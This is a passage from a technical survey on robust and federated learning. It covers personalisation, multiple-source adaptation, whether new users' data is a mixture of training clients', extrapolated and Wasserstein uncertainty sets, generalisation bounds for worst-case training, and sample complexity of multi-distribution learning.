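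Mean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the 10th percentile across reviewers rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are small, but group DRO did worse than average training on the same benchmark. They are also uncertain, because the results for average training varied by about one point over three runs. In experiments that trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which takes less compute, mean accuracy rose in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and the 10th percentile never fell. The evidence that adaptation helps is therefore fairly convincing, but 20 reviews apparently reveal only a little about how a person assigns star ratings.

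A second experiment produced a far larger gain. The model had to predict how a particular annotator had rated the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale, and annotators often disagreed about the same sentence. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when the model also received the annotator's profile, twelve entries including age, income, region and politics. It's hard to believe that demographics predict opinions this well. Twelve such entries nearly identify a person, so the model could have learned individual habits if the test annotators had also labelled training sentences. Zhu and colleagues describe the Amazon reviewers as unseen but don't say this about the annotators, so the Amazon result is the better guide to new users.

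### Weighting source models by the input

An older approach keeps a separate model for each source and relies most on the model whose source probably produced the input. The 2008 analysis by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, starts with $k$ sources. Source $i$ has an input distribution $q_i(x)$ and a model $h_i$ whose expected loss there is at most $\epsilon$ (here a loss, not Zhu and colleagues' probability). The combined prediction is

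$$\rho_1(x)\,h_1(x)+\dots+\rho_k(x)\,h_k(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad \rho_i(x)=\frac{z_i\,q_i(x)}{z_1q_1(x)+\dots+z_kq_k(x)}.$$

If the sources occur in proportions $z$, then $\rho_i(x)$ is the probability that source $i$ produced $x$.

A fixed blend of the models can fail badly. Suppose source 1 produces only input $a$, whose correct output is 1, and source 2 produces only input $b$, whose correct output is 0. Model 1 always outputs 1 and model 2 always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own source. Any fixed blend outputs the same number $c$ for both inputs. On an equal mixture of the sources, its average absolute error is $\tfrac12(1-c)+\tfrac12c=\tfrac12$, whatever $c$ is. The weighted rule uses model 1 on $a$ and model 2 on $b$, so its error is zero.

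If the engineer knows the proportions of the new mixture and uses them as $z$, the combined loss is at most $\epsilon$, as long as the loss is convex in the prediction. More surprisingly, one choice of $z$ works for every mixture. Mansour and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that some $z$ gives the combined predictor almost the same loss on every source, and therefore on every mixture. Its loss on the mixture with proportions $z$ is at most $\epsilon$, so its loss on any mixture can exceed $\epsilon$ only by an amount that can be made as small as desired. Equal weights on $k$ sources guarantee only a loss of at most $k\epsilon$, which is 50% for ten sources with a 5% loss on each.

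The proof shows that good weights exist but not how to find them, as *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* points out. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives algorithms for finding them under cross-entropy and other losses.

This method adapts to the input, not the user. The two users with opposite labels have the same $q_i(x)$, so the weights are the same for every input, and the combination is a fixed classifier with an error rate of at least 1/2 on one of them. The 2008 guarantee avoids this case by assuming that each input has a single correct output. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, relax the assumption slightly. If each source's labelling rule differs from the new user's by an average loss of at most $\delta$ on that user's inputs, the bound grows by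 $k\delta$. With ten sources, even a $\delta$ of 0.02 adds 0.2.

The guarantee also extends to a new user whose input distribution is not a mixture of the sources. If some mixture of the sources makes every input at least a third as common as it is for this user, the loss is at most about $3\epsilon$. In one experiment, two models were each trained on 1,000 reviews from a single product category and tested on an equal mix of two other categories. The weighted combination could do much better than either model alone. However, using it requires storing every source's model and an estimate of that source's input distribution, which is feasible for a few hospitals but not for a million phones.

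### A few labels and many sources

A few labelled examples can identify a new user's rule when unlabelled data can't. For the two users with opposite rules, one correctly labelled example is enough. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the majority of five labels still identifies the right rule 99% of the time.

*Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and Cai, 2026) applies this idea to hospital models that have become less accurate since their release. The hospital has a few labelled recent records and many unlabelled ones. The sources are other hospitals, or the same hospital in earlier years. The method requires only that some mixture of the sources resembles the target, whereas most methods for borrowing data look for individual sources that resemble it.

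Suppose the model has one coefficient, whose true value is 0.5 at the target hospital, 0 at source 1 and 1 at source 2. The average of the two source values equals the target's value, although neither is close to it. Suppose also that the target's few labels give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2. If each source's estimate has a standard error of 0.06, their average has a standard error of about 0.04.

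The hospital doesn't know the right mixture, of course, and has to infer it from its own noisy estimate. Let $\beta_0$ be the coefficients estimated from the target's labels, and let the columns of $B$ hold these and each source's coefficients, after an adjustment for differences in inputs. The method, called GUARD, chooses non-negative weights $\gamma$ that add up to one and minimise

$$\gamma^{\top}V\gamma+\lambda\,\|B\gamma-\beta_0\|^2.$$

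The first term is the blend's statistical uncertainty, which $V$ measures. The second is the blend's distance from the target's own estimate, measured by how much the two differ in their predictions for the target's patients. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the model stays to the estimate from the few target labels and the less it draws on the sources.

The uncertainty term is essential. Xiong and colleagues show that if the aim were only to minimise the worst excess loss relative to the target's own best model, over all mixtures of target and sources, the answer would be that model. Borrowing from the sources is useful because 200 labels, say, can't determine 20 coefficients very precisely, while choosing a mixture of five sources requires estimating only a few numbers.

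Xiong and colleagues tested GUARD in a simulation with 200 labelled records from the target and 2,000 from each of five sources. The squared error was 0.16 with the target's labels alone, 0.038 for a form of group DRO and 0.017 for GUARD. When the population later drifted in random directions, GUARD's error rose to 0.062, more slowly than any other method's. The simulated target was a mixture of recent sources plus a deviation, which suits a method built on mixtures. Xiong and colleagues also report that GUARD stayed accurate for several years at predicting disease activity in rheumatoid arthritis from real records.

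GUARD requires a weaker assumption than worst-case training. It blends the sources' labelling rules but keeps the target's own inputs, so data from a new scanner or an older patient population doesn't have to be a mixture of the sources' data. It also doesn't have to cover every mixture, because the labels rule most of them out.

### Users whom adaptation leaves behind

Adaptation works best for people with plenty of data, who may not be the ones who most need it. In the Twitter dataset that Pillutla and colleagues used, the median account had 69 tweets. Somebody who has just installed an app has no data, so the first predictions for them have to come from a shared model, and the choice between average and worst-case training still matters for them.

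Pillutla and colleagues point out that personalisation methods also usually minimise the average error across users, and so can neglect the tail as FedAvg does. In their tests, fine-tuning gave all writers much lower error rates overall, but the 90th percentile was still 1.6 times the mean, compared with 1.7 times before. On the Amazon reviews, the gap between mean accuracy and the 10th percentile stayed at 17 points. They suggest combining personalisation with Δ-FL, although this improved the 90th percentile by at most 0.02 points in their test.

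Clients also differ in computing power. Liang and Tay (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning*, consider clients that can run only part of a model, in some cases 1/64 of its parameters. Earlier methods cut every client's version from the same shared model, and accuracy varied most among clients with the smallest versions. Liang and Tay instead have the server generate a model for each client from a short numerical summary of that client's inputs, then keep as many of the largest parameters as the client can handle.

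This saves the client some work but requires it to send the summary to the server. Other forms of adaptation can require sending more data. Amazon reviews are already public, but a keyboard that used 20 private messages in the same way would expose them to the company if the model ran on its servers. The annotator profiles included race, income and politics. Fine-tuning on the device avoids sending any of this, but then nobody else can easily check how well the personal model works.

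In hospitals, that check may be subject to legal rules. Xiong and colleagues note that medical device rules restrict when and how a manufacturer may modify an approved model, and leave it unclear how to evaluate the updated version. They therefore keep the approved model and add a small correction to its output. This correction is easier to inspect than a retrained network, but it can't fix every kind of error.

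## Is a new user's data a mixture of the training users' data?

A guarantee over mixtures covers a new user only if that user's distribution equals $\sum_i\pi_iq_i$ for some weights in the mixture set. Whether such weights exist depends largely on how users differ.

### Label proportions and slanted letters

Suppose all clients write threes and sevens, and differ only in how often they write each. Let $s_i(y)$ be the share of digit $y$ in client $i$'s writing, and let $r(x\mid y)$ be the distribution of images of that digit, which is the same for everyone. Then

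$$\sum_i\pi_iq_i(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i\pi_is_i(y)\Big)\,r(x\mid y).$$

A mixture of clients is therefore equivalent to another writer of the same kind, whose digit shares are a weighted average of the clients' shares. If one client writes only threes and another only sevens, every possible new writer of threes and sevens is a mixture of the two. With ten digits, ten clients who each write only one, different digit are enough.

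A new user's data may not be a mixture of the training users' data, even if every digit they write appears in the training data. Suppose one client writes 75% threes and 25% sevens, and another writes 25% threes and 75% sevens. Every mixture of their data contains between 25% and 75% threes, so none matches a new user who writes only threes. If the model's loss is 0.4 on threes and 0 on sevens, the clients' losses are 0.3 and 0.1, and no mixture has a loss above 0.3, but the new user's loss is 0.4.

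When artificial clients are made by dividing a pool of images by label, a new client's data is exactly a mixture of the training clients' data, but real writers also differ in style. Suppose writer 1's letters all lean 20 degrees to the left and writer 2's all lean 20 degrees to the right. A mixture takes each letter from one writer or the other, so it contains no upright letters. The data of somebody who writes upright is therefore not a mixture of theirs, whatever the weights, even though upright is halfway between their slants.

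The upright writer does lie between the training writers in another sense. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) note in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that interpolating the parameters would be natural for a generative model, which produces data from a few parameters. If slant is one of those parameters, the upright writer is the midpoint between the left-leaning and right-leaning writers. But the algebra behind the mixture guarantee doesn't apply here, because the loss at the midpoint is not the average of the losses at the ends. A model that has learned left-leaning and right-leaning shapes separately could do worse on upright letters than on either.

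Having more clients helps if some of them write upright. Laguel and colleagues reason this way when they expect a representative sample of clients to approximate any new device. Their argument is less convincing when people differ in many ways at once. Suppose handwriting varies in 20 independent habits, each with two equally common forms, and every word shows all 20. There are about a million combinations, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 training clients shares a new writer's combination is just under 1%. If none does, mixing other clients' data doesn't help, because every word in the mixture still has the wrong combination.

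Some methods don't need a new source's whole distribution to be a mixture of the training sources' distributions. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with many variables by a few directions that capture most of the variance. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) proves that a worst-case version of PCA keeps its guarantee for any new source whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the training sources' matrices. For instance, if one source produces only the values $\pm1$ and another only $\pm3$, a source that produces $\pm2$ is not a mixture of them, but its variance of 4 lies between their variances of 1 and 9, so the guarantee covers it. In data on gas exchange between ecosystems and the atmosphere, Fries and colleagues split the world's climate regions into training and test regions in 20 ways. Compared with PCA on the pooled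 data, their method increased the explained variance in the worst test region by a median of 16.6% and reduced the average over the training regions by 7.5%. Most losses depend on far more than the covariance, though, so this weaker condition isn't enough for a typical classifier.

### A bound for users outside the set

Mohri and colleagues also give a bound for users whose data is not a mixture. Suppose losses lie between 0 and $M$, and let $v$ be the largest expected loss over the mixture set $\Lambda$. Leaving out the terms for estimation from finite samples, the expected loss on any distribution $D$ is at most

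$$v+M\,\min_{\pi\in\Lambda}\|D-p_\pi\|_1.$$

The $\ell_1$ distance $\|D-p_\pi\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible examples. The bound holds because moving an amount $\delta$ of probability from one example to another contributes at least $\delta$ to the distance and can raise the expected loss by at most $M\delta$.

If 90% of a user's examples come from a mixture in the set and 10% are of a kind that no client produces, the distance is at most 0.2. With $M=1$ and $v=0.4$, the bound is 0.6, which is still informative because it is below the largest possible loss, $M$. For the upright writer, the distance is 2, because the user and the mixture have no examples in common and each has a total probability of 1. The added term is $2M$, so the bound is useless. A more careful calculation halves this term, since a distance of 2 means moving only one unit of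 probability, but the resulting bound of $v+M$ is still no better than the trivial bound of $M$.

Distributions don't have to look very different for this to happen. Suppose images have 784 pixels with independent, normally distributed noise in each pixel, and a new scanner brightens every pixel by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. People would hardly notice the change, but the $\ell_1$ distance between the old and new distributions is 1.68. If the scanner brightens every pixel by a fifth of a standard deviation, the distance is 1.99. The distance combines the small differences in all the pixels, whether or not the change affects the model.

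Other measures count only the differences that a given class of classifiers can detect. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) uses one of these, called the $\mathcal H$-divergence, and proves that if all training sources are within $\epsilon$ of each other, so are all mixtures of them. It therefore proposes transforming the data to make the sources hard to tell apart. An encoder that straightened every letter would bring the upright writer close to the other two. But the result applies only to mixtures, and an encoder trained on the two slanted writers may not treat upright letters the same way.

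### Testing a user's data

An engineer who has some of a user's data can test whether it is a mixture of the training users' data. *Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Kumar and Rubinfeld, 2019) studies the case of two known sources and a finite number of possible examples. Its method estimates the weights by assuming that the user's data is a mixture, then checks whether the data fits that mixture.

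Suppose 90% of writer 1's letters lean left and 10% are upright, while 20% of writer 2's are upright and 80% lean right. A new user's letters are 30% left, 40% upright and 30% right. Only writer 1 produces left-leaning letters, so matching the new user's 30% requires a weight of one third on writer 1. That mixture is 30% left, 17% upright and 53% right. The new user's distribution is at an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.47 from it, so with enough letters the test would reject the mixture.

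If the engineer knows both sources exactly, the test needs about $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to a constant factor, where $N$ is the number of possible examples and $\epsilon$ is the smallest distance the test must detect. If the engineer has only samples of the sources, it needs about $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2+N^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$. For single words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and $\epsilon=0.1$, these formulas give about 10,000 words in the first case and 20,000 in the second. An image of 784 black or white pixels has $2^{784}$ possible values, so nobody could collect enough examples.

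In practice the engineer has to test a summary of the data instead. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) summarizes each of three sources by the distribution of a few characteristics, fits the mixture weights at 16 points, and uses the remaining gap to detect targets that are not mixtures. If the target's summary is not a mixture of the sources' summaries, then the target's full distribution is not a mixture of the sources' distributions. But the full distribution may not be a mixture even when the summary is. For example, the upright writer's average slant equals that of an even mixture of the two slanted writers, and a summary of ink colour would not measure slant.

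Without labels, the test also misses differences in labelling rules. It can miss rare examples too. If one scan in 100 has an artefact that no training hospital's scans have, a sample of 100 scans has a 37% chance of not including the artefact. Passing the test establishes only that the data is within some distance of a mixture. Aliakbarpour and colleagues guarantee a correct answer, with probability at least two thirds, for exact mixtures and for distributions more than $\epsilon$ away from every mixture, but not for anything in between. Even when comparing data with a single known distribution, telling "nearly the same" from "very different" takes almost as many examples as there are possible values.

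A server that can't see anyone's data could run a rougher test using losses. It would send the same few models to the clients and the new user, who would report their losses on each. If the user's data is a mixture of the clients' data, a single set of weights $\pi$ must average the clients' losses to the user's loss on every model. Suppose client 1's losses on two models are 0.1 and 0.6, and client 2's are 0.6 and 0.1. Any mixture's two losses then add up to 0.7, so the data of a user with losses of 0.2 and 0.2 can't be a mixture, even though both models do well on it. A user who fails the test isn't covered by the guarantee, but the model may still do well for them.

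### Letting the weights go below zero

One way to cover more users is to extrapolate the differences between clients. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, keep the requirement that the weights add up to one but let each weight fall as low as $-a$. The worst case then has a simple form:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_i\pi_i=1\\ \pi_i\ge-a}}\sum_i\pi_iF_i=\max_iF_i+a\sum_i\Big(\max_jF_j-F_i\Big).$$

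The first term is the ordinary worst-case loss, and the second penalizes unequal losses. With losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and a minimum weight of $-0.5$, the worst case puts weight $-0.5$ on the easier client and 1.5 on the harder one, which gives $0.3+0.5\times0.2=0.40$.

This is exactly the loss of the person who writes only threes. The same weights, applied to the two clients' shares of threes, give $1.5\times75\%-0.5\times25\%=100\%$. Extrapolation is correct for this user, whom no ordinary mixture can reproduce. But a minimum weight of $-1$ would allow a writer with 125% threes and $-25\%$ sevens. This writer's loss of 0.5 is higher than any real mix of threes and sevens could produce, so the worst case that training minimizes would be a user who cannot exist. The method also cannot represent the upright writer, because combining two distributions without upright letters cannot produce any,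 whether the weights are positive or negative.

Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits like those of Eastwood and colleagues. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test source. Writing the test source as a combination of the training sources therefore takes weights of 8 and $-7$. Average training gave 17.1% accuracy on the test source, and worst-case training over ordinary mixtures gave 22.3%. Extrapolation reached 66.1%, and a simpler version that penalises the variance of the losses reached 68.7%. A model that relies on colour has different losses on the two training sources, so a strong enough penalty makes it rely on shape instead.

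Some of these accuracies come from tuning on the test source, which is impossible for a real unseen user. On a standard set of benchmarks, with tuning only on the training sources, the variance penalty did about as well as average training. Its accuracy on four datasets was between 0.8 points lower and 0.5 points higher.

The penalty can also do harm. A model with a loss of 0.3 on both clients has an objective of 0.30, which is better than the 0.40 of a model with losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Training may therefore make the first client worse off without helping the second. This is reasonable if the gap between the clients would widen for new users, as it does for somebody who writes only threes, but pointless if the second client's labels are just noisier. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these cases, and it performed poorly in simulations where some data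 was inherently harder to predict.

### Leaving room around each client

A different kind of set includes the distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of each client's. This distance is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two letters is their difference in slant, the upright writer is 20 degrees from each of the slanted writers, so a set with a radius of 20 degrees around each client includes the upright writer.

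If tilting a letter by one degree changes the model's loss by at most 0.01, a radius of 20 degrees adds at most 0.2 to each client's loss. With client losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the guarantee is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This improves on the $\ell_1$ bound, which was useless for the upright writer. However, the set also contains a writer whose letters lean 40 degrees to the left, and training has to guard against this writer as well as the upright one.

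*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with mixtures. Its set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of each client's data, and every mixture of such distributions. As with ordinary mixtures, the worst case puts all the weight on one client, but that client's loss is now the highest over all distributions within its radius. The algorithm approximates this worst case by moving each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved. It then increases the weights of the clients whose moved examples have the highest losses, and updates the model.

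The result depends on what counts as a short move. A common choice for images lets inputs move but keeps labels fixed. The set then allows for new handwriting, but the proportions of threes and sevens can change only when clients are mixed.

Some papers use the same sets for a narrower purpose. In *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and Liu and colleagues' related work on federated averaging, the radius allows only for sampling error, and the deployed population must still be a mixture of the clients. Liu and colleagues derive the radius from the number of examples, which avoids guesswork but gives large values. When the number of dimensions $m$ is large, halving the radius takes $2^m$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for ten dimensions.

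The probabilities also multiply across clients. If each of 100 radii is large enough with probability 99%, there is only a 37% chance that they all are. Liu and colleagues give a better bound for similar clients, since one client's set may contain every client's true distribution when the clients are similar. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) also builds its set from mixtures of distributions near each client, and applies it to classifiers trained with privacy protection.

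Bad data makes the radius harder to choose. If 1% of a client's examples are errors that lie 1,000 units from the rest, they alone add about 10 units to the distance between the sample and the true distribution. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, point out that a radius large enough to allow for this also admits many unlikely distributions, which makes the model too cautious. Their distance lets the adversary drop examples for a penalty that depends on the fraction dropped, not on how far away the examples lie. The penalty for dropping 1% is about 0.01 times a constant that the engineer chooses.

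In a simulation with three clients and 5% to 10% corrupted data, Wang and colleagues' method was 95.4% accurate. The method of Mohri and colleagues was 61.5% accurate, and two methods with ordinary Wasserstein sets were 74.5% and 77.1% accurate. Wang and colleagues gave their method an estimate of the clean data's mean. The experiment supports their treatment of outliers, but it provides no evidence about unseen users because the test data came from the same three clients.

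### Certificates for a changed population

In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2024) calculate how badly an already trained model could perform on a different population of clients. Their example is a developer who can test an app on users in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York.

If the population stays the same, no mixture assumption is needed. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen clients each provide 1,000 examples, losses range from 0 to 1, and 10% of these clients have a measured loss of 0.40 or more. Their theorem then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most about 17% of the population has a true loss of 0.47 or more. The extra seven percentage points allow for the limited number of clients, and the extra 0.07 in loss allows for the limited number of examples per client.

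When the population changes, the calculation depends on whether the new population contains new kinds of people. If New York has the same kinds of users in different proportions, the server can find the weights that give the highest average of the clients' losses, subject to a limit on how far the weights depart from equality. This limit can be on the variance of the weights, scaled so that their average is 1. For the three clients with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, a variance limit of 0.25 raises the average from 0.30 to 0.41, before the allowances for sampling. Each client only has to report its loss once.

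If New York has kinds of users that Hong Kong lacks, the server allows each client's data to shift by some Wasserstein distance and finds the worst loss within that distance. The distances can differ between clients as long as their average stays within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the server searches for the allocation that gives the highest loss. The resulting certificate bounds the new population's average loss but not each user's loss, since one user could be very far from every training client if the others are close.

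Najafi and colleagues checked the certificates on simulated clients, whose images differed in resolution, colour or random distortions. The bounds held and were fairly tight. Each calculation used a limit on the shift, $\varepsilon$, which they assume is known. They point out that no certificate is possible without some such limit.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and average training

Many researchers believe that average training can interpolate between known sources but not extrapolate beyond them. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this belief mathematically. They define interpolation as mixing the sources with nonnegative weights, and extrapolation as mixing them with weights that can be slightly negative, as in Krueger and colleagues' method.

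They study a repeated game. In each round, a learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses the weights, and the learner incurs the resulting loss and then sees the weights. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Each source's loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

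For interpolation, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee grows like $\log T$, and average training over all the rounds so far achieves this rate. For extrapolation, if the adversary can react to the learner's choices, no learner can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink. If the adversary must fix all its weights in advance, the best achievable regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and average training with added noise achieves it. Ignoring constants, the regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 for interpolation and 0.01 for extrapolation against an adversary that fixes its weights in advance.

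Computation is a much bigger obstacle. Extrapolation subtracts one convex loss from another, and the result may have many separate low points. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing shrinking regret per round is then NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. The noisy version of average training avoids this only by assuming access to a separate solver for the hard minimisation problem.

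These results seem to contradict the coin-toss example of Mohri and colleagues, in which average training had a higher worst-case loss even with unlimited data. The results differ because Rosenfeld and colleagues let the learner update the model after every round. If client 2, whose labels are coin tosses, appeared in every round, average training would soon move towards the model that suits it. Worst-case training would choose that model from the start, and would keep it even if only client 1 ever appeared. The repeated game is much like the situation of a keyboard maker that releases a new model every month, but not that of a hospital that installs a model once and can't easily change it. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the one-round worst case is appropriate where a single mistake could be fatal.

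### How wide the set should be

Extending the mixture set never lowers the guaranteed loss, because the maximum is taken over more distributions. For two clients with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the guaranteed loss rose from 0.3 to 0.4 with extrapolation and to 0.5 with a radius of 20 degrees. Training on a wider set also uses more of the model's capacity for users who may not exist. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that even the ordinary worst case is often too pessimistic, since nobody chooses real users to defeat the model.

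The engineer also has to choose a minimum weight or a radius without data from the users it is meant to cover. If those users could supply enough data to measure their distance from the training clients, it would often be better to use that data to adapt the model to them. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize methods that require the new distribution to be within a given distance of every source, because choosing those distances takes prior knowledge that is hard to get. They also object to using the set of all mixtures, because it has no parameter that can be adjusted to make the method less cautious.

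They propose to learn the set from the differences between the sources. In one of their examples, a coffee retailer uses sales of existing products to decide how much of a new product to stock. The method represents each product's demand distribution as a point in an abstract space, where similar distributions are close together, and fits a ball around the points. If the new product comes from the same population as the old ones, its distribution lies in the ball with high probability. This replaces the unknown radius with an assumption that average training also makes, that old and new sources are independent draws from one population.

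Under that assumption, a simpler guarantee needs neither a radius nor mixtures. Suppose an engineer measures a finished model's loss on 99 randomly chosen clients who took no part in training, and then one more user arrives from the same population. Each of these 100 people is equally likely to have the highest loss, so the chance that the new user's loss exceeds all the others is at most 1%. This holds whether the new user writes upright, slants both ways or resembles nobody else. The guarantee doesn't limit how high the new user's loss could be when it does exceed the others, and it no longer holds if the population changes.

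## Does a low worst-case loss in training carry over to fresh data?

Even if a new user's data is exactly a mixture of the training clients' data, the guarantee is about expected losses, which the engineer has to estimate from a sample of each client's data. Mohri and colleagues bound the error in these estimates, and the bound is looser for mixtures that put more weight on clients with few examples.

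### The bound, term by term

Suppose client $i$ supplies $m_i$ examples, $m$ in total, and the model's average loss on them is $\hat F_i(w)$. Losses lie between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class and every mixture in the mixture set satisfy

$$F(w;p_\pi)\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i\hat F_i(w)\;+\;2R(\pi)\;+\;M\varepsilon\;+\;M\sqrt{\frac{s(\pi)}{2m}\log\frac{N_\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

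The left side is the loss on fresh data from the mixture. The first term on the right is the average of the training losses, weighted by the same mixture. Worst-case training directly reduces only this term.

$R(\pi)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models' losses can follow a random sequence of plus and minus signs. If the class is flexible enough to fit noise, a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on fresh data. The next term is needed because the bound must hold for infinitely many mixtures at once. Mohri and colleagues check $N_\varepsilon$ mixtures, chosen so that every other mixture is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of these, and add $M\varepsilon$ to cover the difference.

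The last term covers the risk of an unrepresentative sample. It depends on the skewness,

$$s(\pi)=m\sum_i\frac{\pi_i^2}{m_i}=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,a),\qquad a_i=\frac{m_i}{m},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the measure of distance from the training proportions that Mohri and colleagues also use as a penalty. A weighted average of $m$ losses is about as noisy as a plain average of $m/s(\pi)$ losses, so skewness is the factor by which the weights shrink the sample. Take three clients with 100 examples each. For the blended user with weights $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$, the skewness is $3\times(0.04+0.04+0.36)=1.32$, and the 300 examples are worth about 227. For a user identical to client 3, the skewness is 3 and they are worth 100, since the other clients' examples tell us nothing about that user's loss.

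### All mixtures against capped ones

The skewness of a mixture set is the largest value that any mixture in it reaches. With $n$ clients of equal size, $s(\pi)=n\sum_i\pi_i^2$. The weights add up to one, so the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest weight:

$$s(\pi)=n\sum_i\pi_i^2\;\le\;n\,\max_i\pi_i.$$

If the set contains every mixture, a single client can have weight 1 and the skewness is $n$. If the set caps each weight at $1/(\theta n)$, as Δ-FL does, the skewness is at most $1/\theta$, however many clients there are. When the mixture matches the training proportions, the skewness is 1 and the bound becomes the ordinary one for average training.

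When clients differ in size, the worst case puts all the weight on the smallest client, and the skewness is $m/\min_i m_i$. (The preprint of *Agnostic Federated Learning* gives $\max_i 1/m_i$, which can't be right, because skewness is never below 1 and the paper's own definition includes the factor $m$.) The effective sample size is then $\min_i m_i$. If one phone out of thousands has four examples, the guarantee over all mixtures is no stronger than one based on four examples.

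The handwriting data that Pillutla and colleagues used gives a sense of scale. It has 1,730 writers, with a median of 179 images. Suppose each has exactly 179, losses lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer fixed the model before seeing any of the data, so that the complexity term disappears. The worst mixture is always a single client, so checking 1,730 clients is enough and $\varepsilon$ can be zero. The 95% error margins for every client at once and for the overall average are

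$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1730/0.05)}{2\times179}}\approx0.17\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.05)}{2\times1730\times179}}\approx0.002.$$

If no client's measured loss is above 0.40, the engineer can be confident only that no client's true loss is above 0.57. The margin for the average loss is small enough to ignore.

Capping the weights helps, but by less than you would expect from the skewness. At $\theta=1/2$ the skewness is 2, and the margin for any one capped mixture is about 0.003. But the guarantee has to hold for every possible half of the clients, and there are about $e^{1195}$ ways to choose 865 clients out of 1,730. The bound includes the logarithm of this number, which raises the margin to 0.06, about a third of the margin for every client.

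Noise also affects which clients the training concentrates on. If all 1,730 writers had a true error rate of 15%, the highest measured rate would be about 24% by chance. For a fixed model, the largest measured loss tends to overstate the largest true loss. Worst-case training therefore concentrates on some writers whose measured loss is high only by chance, like the client with four atypical examples.

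Choosing the model using the same data brings back the complexity term, which also grows with the square root of the skewness. Mohri and colleagues bound this term using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For losses of $-1$ or $1$ and a VC dimension of only 10, twice the complexity term is about 0.05 for the average over these writers and 2.25 for all mixtures. The loss has a range of only 2, so the bound for all mixtures is useless. A neural network has a far larger VC dimension.

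Ro and colleagues cite this dependence on the smallest client as a reason to pool clients into domains. Their Stack Overflow data has about 400 training sentences per user, while the smaller of its two domains, questions, has 57.8 million. Pooling users into domains therefore shrinks the sampling error by a factor of roughly 380.

### Choosing whom to sample

Mohri and colleagues take the sample sizes as given, whereas multi-distribution learning lets the learner decide, as it goes, which client to draw from next. For $k$ clients, a VC dimension of $d$ and a permitted excess of $\varepsilon$ in the worst-case error, this reduces the number of examples needed from about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, the bound in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, up to logarithmic factors.

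The product becomes a sum because the two sides of the game need different data, as Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), explain. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each model in a finite class and a weight for each client, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw one new example from a client chosen at random according to the current weights. Use it to lower the probability of models that do badly on it.
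2. Take one stored example from each of the $k$ clients, and raise the weight of clients on whose example the current models do badly.
3. After $k$ repetitions, replace the stored examples with new ones.

The algorithm needs a fresh example at each step to compare models, because the mixture keeps changing. It needs $k$ examples to compare clients, but it can reuse them for $k$ steps, so it uses about two examples per step in total. It takes on the order of $(\log|\mathcal H|+k\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of models. For a finite class, this improves on the bound of Mohri and colleagues by a factor of up to $k$.

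The gap for infinite classes took longer to close. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao listed it as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023). The best method known at the time needed an additional $dk/\varepsilon$ or $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples, whichever was smaller. With $d=1{,}000$, 100 clients and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that adds a million examples to 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Two papers closed the gap in December 2023. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) came within a factor of the lower bound that grows more slowly than any power of $k/\varepsilon$, but its algorithm takes exponential time. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* came within logarithmic factors, and its algorithm uses only ordinary average-loss training on weighted data as a subroutine.

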